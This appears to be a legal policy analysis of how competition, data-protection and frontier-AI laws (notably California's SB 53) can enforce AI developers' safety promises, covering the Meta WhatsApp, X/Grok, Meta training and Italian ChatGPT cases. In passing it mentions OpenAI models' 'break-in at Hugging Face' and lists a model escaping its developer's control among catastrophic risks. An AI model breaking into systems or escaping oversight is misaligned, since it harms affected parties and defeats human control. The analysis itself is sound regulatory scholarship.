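In the Privacy Sandbox case, the CMA never made Google's privacy promise binding. The binding commitments controlled how Google could remove third-party cookies but did not require it to remove them. The CMA was concerned about the removal itself, so when Google gave up the plan, it broke its promise to users but also resolved the CMA's concern.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, was "disappointed" by Google's change of plan in July 2024, having always thought that blocking third-party cookies would be good for consumers. It still encouraged the industry to move to more private methods, and warned that it would consider action against systematic breaches of the law by any company, including Google. But the ICO had no binding promise to enforce. It could act against unlawful uses of cookies, but that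 power did not clearly extend to a browser that merely allowed them.

Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a developer promises to restrict a model with dangerous hacking abilities to approved customers, and rivals complain that it approves only its business partners. A competition authority might obtain a binding commitment to treat all applicants equally. If the developer later opened the model to everyone, the rivals would no longer have a complaint, and the authority would have good grounds to release the developer from the commitment. The developer would have abandoned its safety promise, and no regulator would have had a duty to protect it.

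### Meta's WhatsApp terms

Competition authorities have already intervened against AI developers over access to customers, not safety. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban rival AI assistants from its messaging service, WhatsApp, and the ban took effect on 15 January 2026. The new terms applied to companies whose main product was an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, but businesses could still use AI to answer customers' questions.

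The European Commission's preliminary view was that Meta was probably dominant in messaging and abusing that position. Meta replied that people could get AI assistants from app stores, websites and many other places, according to Geo.tv's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots*. The Commission's case did not cover Italy, whose own authority had opened one in July 2025. By January the Italian authority had ordered Meta to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp there, and the inquiry was still going on when stol.it's *Meta öffnet WhatsApp auf EU-Druck für andere Chatbots* reported that Meta would readmit rivals elsewhere for a fee.

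The Commission rejected that compromise. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition* reported that its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said the fee was too high for rivals to sustain, so Meta was still shutting them out in practice. The head of the company behind Poke, one of the affected assistants, complained that Meta had replaced one anti-competitive restriction with another.

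On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, while the investigation continued. Meta had five days to comply (Stan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*). The order lasts until the case ends, or until June 2029 at the latest, and a breach could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual revenue. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

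The Commission can impose such interim measures only in urgent cases, when it has found an apparent infringement and there is a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. It rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. A company that shut out rivals on safety grounds would probably face the same scrutiny. Even this fast procedure took almost five months from the start of the ban, which is a long time in the AI industry.

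### When a safety promise could fit

A competition authority acting against a single company usually has to show that the company is dominant and abusing that position. Google was dominant in browsers and Meta in messaging. It would be harder to show that any company dominates advanced AI models, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep overtaking one another.

Even a dominant developer could break most of its safety promises without harming competition in the legal sense. If it skipped promised tests of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, it would save money and perhaps release the model sooner than a more careful rival. Competition law doesn't generally forbid a company to spend less on safety, even if that is unfair to rivals in the ordinary sense. In the US, the rival might do better to sue for false advertising.

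Competition law could cover a safety promise if breaking the promise shut rivals out. For example, a dominant developer might promise to apply the same misuse filters to its own apps as to apps that other companies build on its model. If it then quietly exempted its own apps, they would work better than its rivals' apps. An authority could make equal treatment binding, although the developer could comply by removing the filters for everyone.

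In a 2023 case about Facebook, the EU's highest court ruled that a competition authority may take a breach of data-protection law into account when deciding whether a dominant company has abused its position. The same reasoning could perhaps extend to breaches of AI safety laws, but not to voluntary commitments.

Authorities may also come to see some safety measures as anticompetitive. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, cites an analysis in the competition policy publication ProMarket, which argued that Anthropic's decision to limit its Mythos model to selected organisations could violate US law. It also points out that a company that helps set a shared safety threshold can influence when a rival's model reaches the market.

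### Rivals who agree to slow down together

The leading developers could solve the collective-action problem described earlier by agreeing to slow down together, but that agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. They treat a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal "per se", meaning illegal whatever the justification.

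A joint pause looks a lot like an illegal agreement among competitors, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell new products. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause works only if the companies commit to it, verify one another's compliance and punish cheating, but these same features would help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

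Safety may not be a good enough defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association defended by arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the dangers are catastrophic and would mostly affect people who never bought anything from them. But the companies could not count on that. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue regardless of the federal government's view.

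The risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. The table draws on Felstead's analysis and on Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

| Arrangement | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|
| One company pauses alone | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies share reports of attacks and flaws in their models | Fairly low, if they leave out prices, plans and release dates |
| Each company hires the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Higher, because one company's failed test can stop another's work |
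| Companies agree directly to pause together | Highest; a court may treat it as illegal per se |
| A law requires the pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The Seoul commitments carry relatively low competition-law risk because each company made its promise to governments and chose its own thresholds. Competitor clauses raise less concern if each company decides alone whether to apply them, using public information about its rivals. The risk would be much greater if companies began privately exchanging release dates to apply those clauses.

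Even a public offer to coordinate with rivals can lead to antitrust trouble. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to invite its main rival to collude on prices, and Valassis settled. In 2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that it expected the company to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The institute's motive was very different, but it was also telling rivals what Anthropic would do if they joined in.

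European law raises a similar problem. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel emissions better than the law required. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) cites the case as a warning to AI developers. The case shows that companies can break the law by agreeing to hold back a technology, even if they never discuss prices. But the carmakers' agreement kept cars dirtier than they could have been, while an AI pause would aim to reduce harm. EU law also exempts some agreements whose benefits outweigh the restriction, provided consumers get a fair share of those benefits. *Pacing Frontier AI Models* (Huijts) concludes that carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible if they don't keep new companies out.

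### The slowdown proposals of 2026

The question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Among other steps, he proposed that leading developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, which might cover how much computing power they use for training or how far they let AI improve other AI. He acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support, possibly including waivers of competition law, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call the same day, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

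Within a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies agreed to slow down and so made AI subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They don't object to the companies asking Congress or regulators for rules. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

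The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement, and US courts don't accept similar behaviour alone as proof of one. OpenAI can point to its own reasons for pausing work, including its models' break-in at Hugging Face. But it helps the plaintiffs that three chief executives endorsed the same idea on the same day. In November a federal judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That procedural decision did not settle whether the companies had agreed to anything.

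AI companies had also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the companies would be protecting themselves from new competitors.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's competition division, was friendlier and offered to meet with any leading AI company that had a concern. He too suggested existing law was flexible enough. Jonathan Kanter, who held the same job under President Biden, argued that genuine safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

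That is a fair answer for sharing information about attacks, which the FTC and the Justice Department endorsed for cybersecurity in 2014. It's a much weaker answer for a joint slowdown, the one arrangement for which Amodei suggested a waiver. Companies also lack current guidance, because the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and only began asking for views on replacements in February 2026.

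European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen backed the calls to slow down and promised to invite the main developers to talks on supporting their efforts, according to Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). A day later Ribera, the official who would have to judge any agreement, said that competition in AI mitigates risk, according to the headline of Perlman's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* (2026). That view is hard to reconcile with a joint slowdown. On the same day, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about the planned cooperation before judging it.

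### Legal routes to a joint pause

Government approval doesn't necessarily protect companies from antitrust liability. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the US Supreme Court said that officials' knowledge or tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme would not make it legal. An agency can promise not to sue, but only Congress can create an exemption. Mondaq notes that official guidance might persuade a judge in a private case but would not bind the judge.

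Congress has created partial protection against competition claims. A 1993 law reduces the damages companies face over registered joint research projects, but Holland & Knight consider its protection incomplete for an AI slowdown. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives those who follow them a defence against such claims. No court has decided whether an AI pause would qualify.

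The CMA's 2023 guidance on environmental agreements is a more modest model. The CMA invites companies to discuss planned agreements informally and says it does not expect to fine those that do so and follow its advice. An authority could do the same for AI safety agreements without a change in the law, but companies could still face private lawsuits.

Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution. If a law required developers to stop at a certain capability threshold, they would not need to agree on anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since moved in that direction. On 30 November 2026 he set out principles for legislation that included a speed limit on AI improving itself, and said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). A company that delays training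 on its own needs no waiver, but it can end the delay whenever it likes.

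## Data-protection law: suspensions, undertakings and bans

Britain's data-protection regulator could do little when Google kept third-party cookies, because the regulator mainly objected to what a browser let other companies do. Data-protection authorities have far more power over a company that uses personal data itself, and can order it to stop. Since 2023, several AI developers have changed a product or a plan within days or weeks of an authority stepping in. But authorities have rarely gone on to decide whether a company broke the law, and a court has annulled the best-known such decision.

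### What an authority can order

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, covers almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable living person, including using people's posts to train a model. Every use needs a legal basis. Consent is one, but AI developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data without asking if it has a good reason, needs the data, and does not override the interests of the people concerned. Those people can object.

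The GDPR also makes it harder to rewrite a privacy promise. A company that wants to use data for a new purpose has to tell people beforehand, and the new purpose normally has to be compatible with the old one unless they consent. In the Gateway Learning case, the FTC had to derive a similar rule from general principles of fairness.

An authority can choose among several measures, and can combine them.

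| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Warning | Tells a company that something it plans to do is likely to break the law |
| Reprimand | Records that the company broke the law, without a penalty |
| Order to comply | Makes the company change its practices, often by a set date |
| Temporary or permanent ban | Stops the company from using the data |
| Order to erase | Makes the company delete the data |
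| Fine | Costs up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national authorities coordinate, said that an authority might even order a company to delete a model built on unlawfully used data.

If a company operates across the EU, the data-protection authority in the country of its main European establishment normally takes the decisions as lead authority. For Meta, X and OpenAI, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Before the DPC makes a final decision, it must send a draft to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles any remaining disagreement. The process can take years.

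Under the GDPR's urgency procedure (Article 66), any national authority concerned can, in exceptional circumstances, impose a measure on its own territory for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority. If it wants a lasting measure, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision.

Section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 lets the DPC ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit a company's use of data when there is an urgent need to protect people's rights. The DPC can apply before it finishes an investigation, but it must persuade a judge.

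The table compares how authorities dealt with X, Meta and OpenAI.

| | X and Grok | Meta | ChatGPT in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Complaints that X was training on users' posts | Complaints about a planned change of privacy policy | A data leak |
| Tool | Application to the High Court | Request from the DPC | Emergency ban |
| Time to effect | Days after the application, but three months after training began | About a week after the complaints, before training began | Ten days after the leak |
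| What the company conceded | Deleted 12 weeks of posts | Waited almost a year and added safeguards | Added a privacy notice, an opt-out and age checks |
| Was legality decided? | No | Only in a German court's preliminary review | Yes, by the authority, but a court annulled the decision |
| What happened later | An inquiry, still without an announced decision | Training began in May 2025 | The ban ended after a month; a later fine was annulled |

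### X and the High Court

On 7 May 2024 X began using European users' public posts to train xAI's chatbot Grok. Two consumer organisations, Euroconsumers and Altroconsumo, complained that X was collecting more data than it needed and had not clearly explained what it was doing, according to Kelly and O'Shea. X had switched the data sharing on by default. PYMNTS's *X Stops Using Some EU User Posts for AI Training* reported that X only began offering users an opt-out on 16 July.

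The Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked X to stop using the data or to postpone the next version of Grok. X refused, so the DPC went to court in early August. The DPC noted in *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) that no lead authority had ever taken such a step. X called the order the DPC sought "unwarranted, overbroad" and complained of being singled out. But on 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had collected up to 1 August.

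The judge, Leonie Reynolds, said the case was urgent because X seemed to accept that extra protections were necessary but introduced them only months after it started using the data. Even then, the protections did not reach all users at once. This is useful to regulators because a company that adds a safeguard late may be conceding that it was needed from the start.

The case ended on 4 September, when X gave the court a permanent undertaking to delete the posts it had collected for Grok between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and not to use them. These terms, reported in the Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved*, were narrower than the order the DPC had originally sought, which covered the use of X users' data to train any of the company's AI systems. X denied breaking the GDPR.

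The reported terms also include nothing about any models that X had already trained on those posts, although the judge had raised that possibility. Deleting a data set does not remove what a model has learned from it.

The campaign group noyb filed complaints against X in nine countries that August. It objected that the DPC had focused on X's safeguards and lack of cooperation and avoided the main question of whether X could lawfully train on the posts at all. This was a little unfair, since the DPC did claim in court that X was breaking the GDPR. But noyb was right that the question went unanswered, because the case settled before a judge ruled on the DPC's claim.

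On the day the case ended, the Data Protection Commission (2024) asked the EDPB for a formal opinion on AI training, hoping for a consistent approach across Europe. In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used European users' public posts to train Grok. Almost 20 months later the DPC had not announced a decision. It has opened a separate inquiry into sexualised images made with Grok.

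A similar dispute arose in late October 2026, when an AI agent called Grok Bot began collecting "third-party data" to train X's models, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*, which summarises a Politico report. Third-party data includes, for example, holiday photos that someone sends to a friend who uses the agent. The DPC asked X to stop, and X did. Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* describes the stop as applying only for now.

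X had refused a similar request in 2024 but complied this time without going to court. The earlier court case probably helped persuade it, though X also faced two open inquiries. The undertaking did not prevent the new dispute, because it covered only old data and there was no ruling on what X could do next.

### Meta's year-long pause

Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it planned to train its AI models on material from Facebook and Instagram. In June it emailed European users about a new privacy policy, due to take effect on the 26th. According to *AI hot mess* (2025), by the law professor Pesch, noyb asked authorities in 11 countries to use the urgency procedure. Pesch writes that Meta had hidden its objection form so well that media outlets published guides to finding it.

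On 14 June Meta agreed to delay training at the DPC's request, though it said it was disappointed. The DPC did not have to go to court. Meta may have preferred a single negotiation in Dublin to the risk of emergency orders elsewhere. The pause also protected people better than X's undertaking did, because Meta had not yet trained on the data.

Meta resumed on 27 May 2025, about a year later than it first planned, according to Freshfields (2025). By then it had made its notices clearer, improved its objection process, added steps to remove identifying details, and filtered its models' output. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) concludes that the final conditions "bore little resemblance to its original proposal".

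That is fair for the safeguards, but Pesch shows that the scope of the plan had also changed. noyb had read the original policy as covering any public or non-public data. Within days Meta said it would use only public content and would not train its Llama models on posts by minors. In April 2025 it announced that it would also use people's interactions with its AI, and its privacy policy mentioned information from third parties. The final plan therefore covered more than Meta had described in its June 2024 statement.

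The Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to block Meta's training before it started. In a one-page statement published the night before the hearing, the DPC said that Meta had made significant improvements on the DPC's recommendation. At the hearing on 22 May, Hamburg's data-protection authority, which supervises Meta's German office, raised serious concerns and said it would start an urgency procedure.

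The court rejected the application the next day. Its preliminary review found no breach of the GDPR or the EU's Digital Markets Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision*. Hamburg then dropped its urgency procedure for the sake of a consistent European position. The court went further than many experts expected by letting Meta use sensitive information that people had posted, such as health details. Germany's federal data-protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*.

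Pesch thinks the court gave too much weight to the DPC's statement, which cited no provision of the GDPR, and to informal assurances from a Meta manager. Some of this account comes from two people who attended the hearing, one of them on the plaintiff's side. But according to the judgment, as Pesch cites it, the DPC had not yet prohibited the training because it wanted to watch the consequences first. So the court drew support from a regulator that had not made up its mind, Hamburg then deferred to the court, and nobody had examined the question in full.

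A Dutch foundation brought another case in Schleswig-Holstein a month after Meta began the training. In August 2025 the court dismissed the case because it was no longer urgent. Opponents using emergency proceedings therefore had only the few weeks between Meta's announcement and the start date to act.

McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* states that the DPC required Meta and LinkedIn to improve transparency, use less data and protect under-18s, but had not approved either company's training or found that it complied with the law. Meta has nevertheless been training on the data.

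### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so it had no lead authority and each national authority could act on its own territory. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from using the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there.

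A chatbot cannot answer people without handling what they type, so a ban on using personal data shut down the whole service and gave the Garante a great deal of leverage. On 11 April the Garante set out the conditions for lifting the ban, and Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* dates the announcement of ChatGPT's return to 28 April. By then OpenAI had published a privacy notice, given people a way to keep their data out of training, and introduced age checks.

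One of the Garante's conditions required OpenAI to run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May, after the service was back. The Garante found that OpenAI had not done so, and this became one of the grounds for the later fine. OpenAI contested the finding, but the timing suggests that it may have done less to comply once the pressure had eased.

The Garante continued its investigation after the ban ended. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that December, when the fine became public, that the Garante had found OpenAI trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and without telling people enough about it. Other grounds for the fine included OpenAI's failure to notify the Garante of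 the data leak and its lack of age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled the Garante's decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. On 15 February 2024 the DPC had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's only establishment in the EU, which made the DPC its lead authority. The judge ruled that the Garante should then have transferred the case to the DPC, even though it had lawfully opened the case in January 2024.

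The Garante had argued that it could keep the case on breaches that ended before February 2024, and had sent only the continuing breaches to Ireland. The judge saw no legal basis for this distinction. If competence depended on whether a breach had ended, an authority or court would have to examine the merits to decide who had competence. The judge relied instead on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a case can move to a new lead authority until there is a final decision.

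That rule is easy to apply, but it may have left no authority able to act. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argue that the court never explained how Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, and they doubt that Ireland can. On the court's reasoning, a company could launch across Europe without an office, wait for national investigations to build up, and then open a subsidiary to end them all. Their example is DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating separately because it has no EU establishment.

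The court had a partial answer, because other authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to Dublin, but the DPC has yet to announce a decision on them. When the full reasoning came out in May 2026, PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* noted that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's supreme court. No appeal had been reported by early December.

The annulment does not affect the 2023 ban, which OpenAI had not challenged in the case. The judge acknowledged that Article 66 still lets a national authority take provisional measures in urgent cases. So an authority that isn't the lead can probably stop a service for a short time, but a court may annul any fine it imposes afterwards.

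### Quick changes and few precedents

Authorities got the practical changes they wanted from X, Meta and OpenAI before anyone had paid a fine. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defends this approach, describing the regulator's supervision as a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, that lets it influence a product's design before the company starts using people's data. Early intervention matters a lot for AI because it is much easier to keep data out of a model than to remove it later.

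The drawback is that the law remains unclear. The Cross-Border Data Forum counts one final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch period of generative AI. Italy's regulator issued it, and a court has now annulled it. Another company planning to train on its users' posts can copy Meta's safeguards, but it can't know whether they are enough or whether Meta needed all of them. The EDPB's December 2024 opinion clarifies the general principles but leaves authorities to judge each case on its facts.

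The GDPR also has no equivalent of the procedure that competition authorities use to make a company's offer binding. X gave its undertaking to a court, so breaking it could be contempt of court. If Meta dropped one of its safeguards, the DPC could not penalise it just for breaking its word. The DPC would have to show that training without that safeguard broke the GDPR, a question it has so far left open.

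The Data Protection Commission's (DPC) newest agreements have the same weakness, though the regulator has been more direct about the law. AI agents that people connect to their email or messages can read what others have written to them. Several companies had planned to train their models on this material. On 4 December 2026, the DPC announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that the companies had committed not to, and added that such training "is not compliant with the GDPR".

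This goes further than anything the DPC has concluded publicly about Meta's training, and other developers now know what to expect if they try the same thing. But a press statement doesn't bind a court, and a company could still contest it. The DPC also did not name the companies, so outsiders can't check whether a particular company is keeping its promise and have to rely on the DPC, which has said it will work to ensure compliance.

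Companies have less reason to honour an informal agreement if they doubt that a formal case would follow. PPC Land cites noyb's figure that the DPC had collected only 0.6% of the fines it has imposed on large technology companies. Most of the money is tied up in appeals, so the figure overstates the DPC's leniency, but a company deciding whether to cooperate will care less about the maximum fine than about when, if ever, it might have to pay.

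A ban doesn't require the company's cooperation, and it can last if the company won't engage. As of March 2026, the Garante's ban on DeepSeek was still in place. The Cross-Border Data Forum attributes the ban to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. But a ban only puts pressure on a company that wants access to the market. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and changed ChatGPT within a month.

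### Safety promises that involve personal data

Most of the promises companies made in Washington and Seoul have nothing to do with personal data. Data-protection authorities can examine how a company handles people's information, but they have no general power to judge whether a model is dangerous. They therefore cannot make a developer reconsider if it postpones testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, raises the threshold at which it would pause, or adds a competitor clause.

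The overlap is greatest where a safeguard protects users directly. In July 2026 the Garante fined the operator of Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented characters, €158,000. It found problems with age checks and the protection of minors, as well as late paperwork and poor privacy information, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The GDPR requires particular care with children's data, so a company that promised strict age checks and then weakened them could face a similar case. The authority would not need to prove that the company had broken its promise.

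Data-protection law could also give some legal force to the promise to protect model weights, the one that companies kept worst in the study by Wang and colleagues. Researchers have extracted personal details from trained models, and the EDPB accepts in its opinion that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If a model contains personal data, the GDPR's duty to keep such data secure should also cover the model's files. But the duty depends on the risk to the people whose data is in the model, not on what a thief could do with the model's abilities. A developer could escape it by showing that nobody could realistically extract personal data from the model.

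Under the GDPR, a ban on using personal data can close an entire chatbot, as it did in Italy. An authority that wanted to use the GDPR more broadly would still have to justify the ban by the harm to people's data, and a court could strike down a ban whose real purpose was to keep a dangerous model off the market.

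## Laws that require companies to follow their own safety frameworks

Consumer, competition and data-protection authorities can act on a safety promise only when it involves advertising, market power or personal data. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that directly require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Each company still decides what goes into its framework, so these laws make its rules binding without setting how strict they must be. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to reduce the risks from their most powerful models.

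According to Singer and colleagues, California let companies choose their own practices because they hold much of the technical expertise and early rules may lock in practices that don't work. But waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed to serious risks, so SB 53 requires companies to disclose the evidence behind their practices, which will better inform the state when it writes the next law.

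### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (100 trillion trillion). Later rounds of training count towards the total. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold today, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

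The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Always |
| Review the framework | Large developers | At least once a year |
| Publish a material change, with a justification | Large developers | Within 30 days |
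| Publish a report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the time of deployment |
| Send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days |
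| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Always |

The law covers only "catastrophic" risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

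The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models internally. The law does not prescribe a particular approach.

A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to misleading statements, missing documents and unreported incidents. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they have some of the duties.

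One million dollars is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that can be fined. Fines for several violations would add up, but the law has no rule for counting violations.

The ban on misleading statements exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, but the duty to follow the framework has no such exception.

### A worked case: deleting a threshold

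Suppose a large developer's framework sets a threshold for models that can automate AI research and requires tighter security once a model reaches it. On 1 March the company deletes the threshold. Twenty days later, it posts the new framework prominently on its website and explains that the threshold had proved too vague to test.

This is lawful, and the company met the deadline with ten days to spare. It did not need anyone's permission, and it did not have to replace the threshold with an equally strict one. It had to publish a justification, but SB 53 sets no standard for how convincing it must be. If the facts were slightly different, the attorney general would have a case.

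| Change to the facts | Why it is or may be unlawful |
|---|---|
| The company posts the new framework on day 31 | It missed the deadline |
| It posts the new text on day 20 without a reason | The law requires a justification |
| It blames vagueness, but its own tests had shown a model clearly over the line | The justification is misleading |
| On day 10 it assures customers that the threshold still applies | The assurance is misleading |
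| In February it deployed a model over the threshold without the tighter security | It broke the framework then in force, and the later deletion doesn't undo that |
| It deletes every threshold in the framework | The framework may no longer cover one of its ten required subjects |

A release on day 10 is harder to judge. Suppose the company deletes the old threshold internally, then deploys a model that would have crossed it before telling anyone about the change. The company would argue that its framework had already changed and that the law gave it 30 days to publish the new one. The attorney general could answer that the company has to follow its published framework, because the law requires publication. The law's text doesn't settle this, and no court has ruled on it. If the company is right, it can loosen a rule, release the model, and explain the change up to 30 days later.

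The same gap would have helped xAI, which released a coding model that exceeded xAI's own honesty limit in 2025, before SB 53 applied. Under the company's reading of the law, xAI could have exempted coding models on the day of the release and published the exemption weeks later.

SB 53 therefore makes it illegal for a company to make a material change to its framework quietly, but the company can still weaken the framework openly. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation considers this a basic flaw. It points out that a company could lawfully write that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. It also doubts that the state could detect any but the worst violations without mandatory outside checks.

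John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point and, like Dean Ball, argues against detailed rules because AI is changing quickly. That is a good reason to let companies choose their methods, but a less convincing reason to set no minimum at all, since a legislature could require reasonable safeguards without specifying them.

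### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, and so avoided making its best-known promises enforceable. Those promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic said "will remain our voluntary safety policy" and reflects its view of best practice even where that differs from what the law requires.

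Less than eight weeks after SB 53 came into force, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. The law's 30-day rule did not apply because the promise was in Anthropic's voluntary policy. Anthropic chose to publish its reasons anyway.

The criticism is that the state can't enforce the document people read, and Gallagher complains that the one it can enforce is much thinner. A customer or journalist who hears that Anthropic must by law follow its safety framework could easily think of the document the state can't enforce.

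Anthropic's approach has a reasonable defence. If breaking any sentence of an ambitious policy could cost a company $1 million, its lawyers would cut the ambitious sentences, and the public would get one thin document instead of a thin one and a detailed one. A voluntary policy can also include goals that a company isn't sure it can achieve, such as the research goals in Anthropic's Roadmap. This is a good argument against a legal duty to follow the voluntary policy, but a much weaker one against a duty to announce changes to it, because Anthropic already publishes a changelog and would lose little if the law required one.

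The compliance framework is weaker than the voluntary policy in some respects, but according to Anthropic's announcement, it covers cyberattacks as well as radiological and nuclear threats, which the 2026 rewrite of the voluntary policy left out of its commitments.

The state also has some power over the voluntary policy. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic falsely announced that it had protected a model as its Responsible Scaling Policy requires, the attorney general could sue over the announcement. But the ban would not stop Anthropic from openly changing the policy.

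OpenAI now has a separate document too, the Frontier Governance Framework, which Mondaq reports it released in May 2026 to match the requirements of California, New York and Illinois.

### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards. OpenAI had left them out because it read its own framework as requiring them only for models with long-range autonomy.

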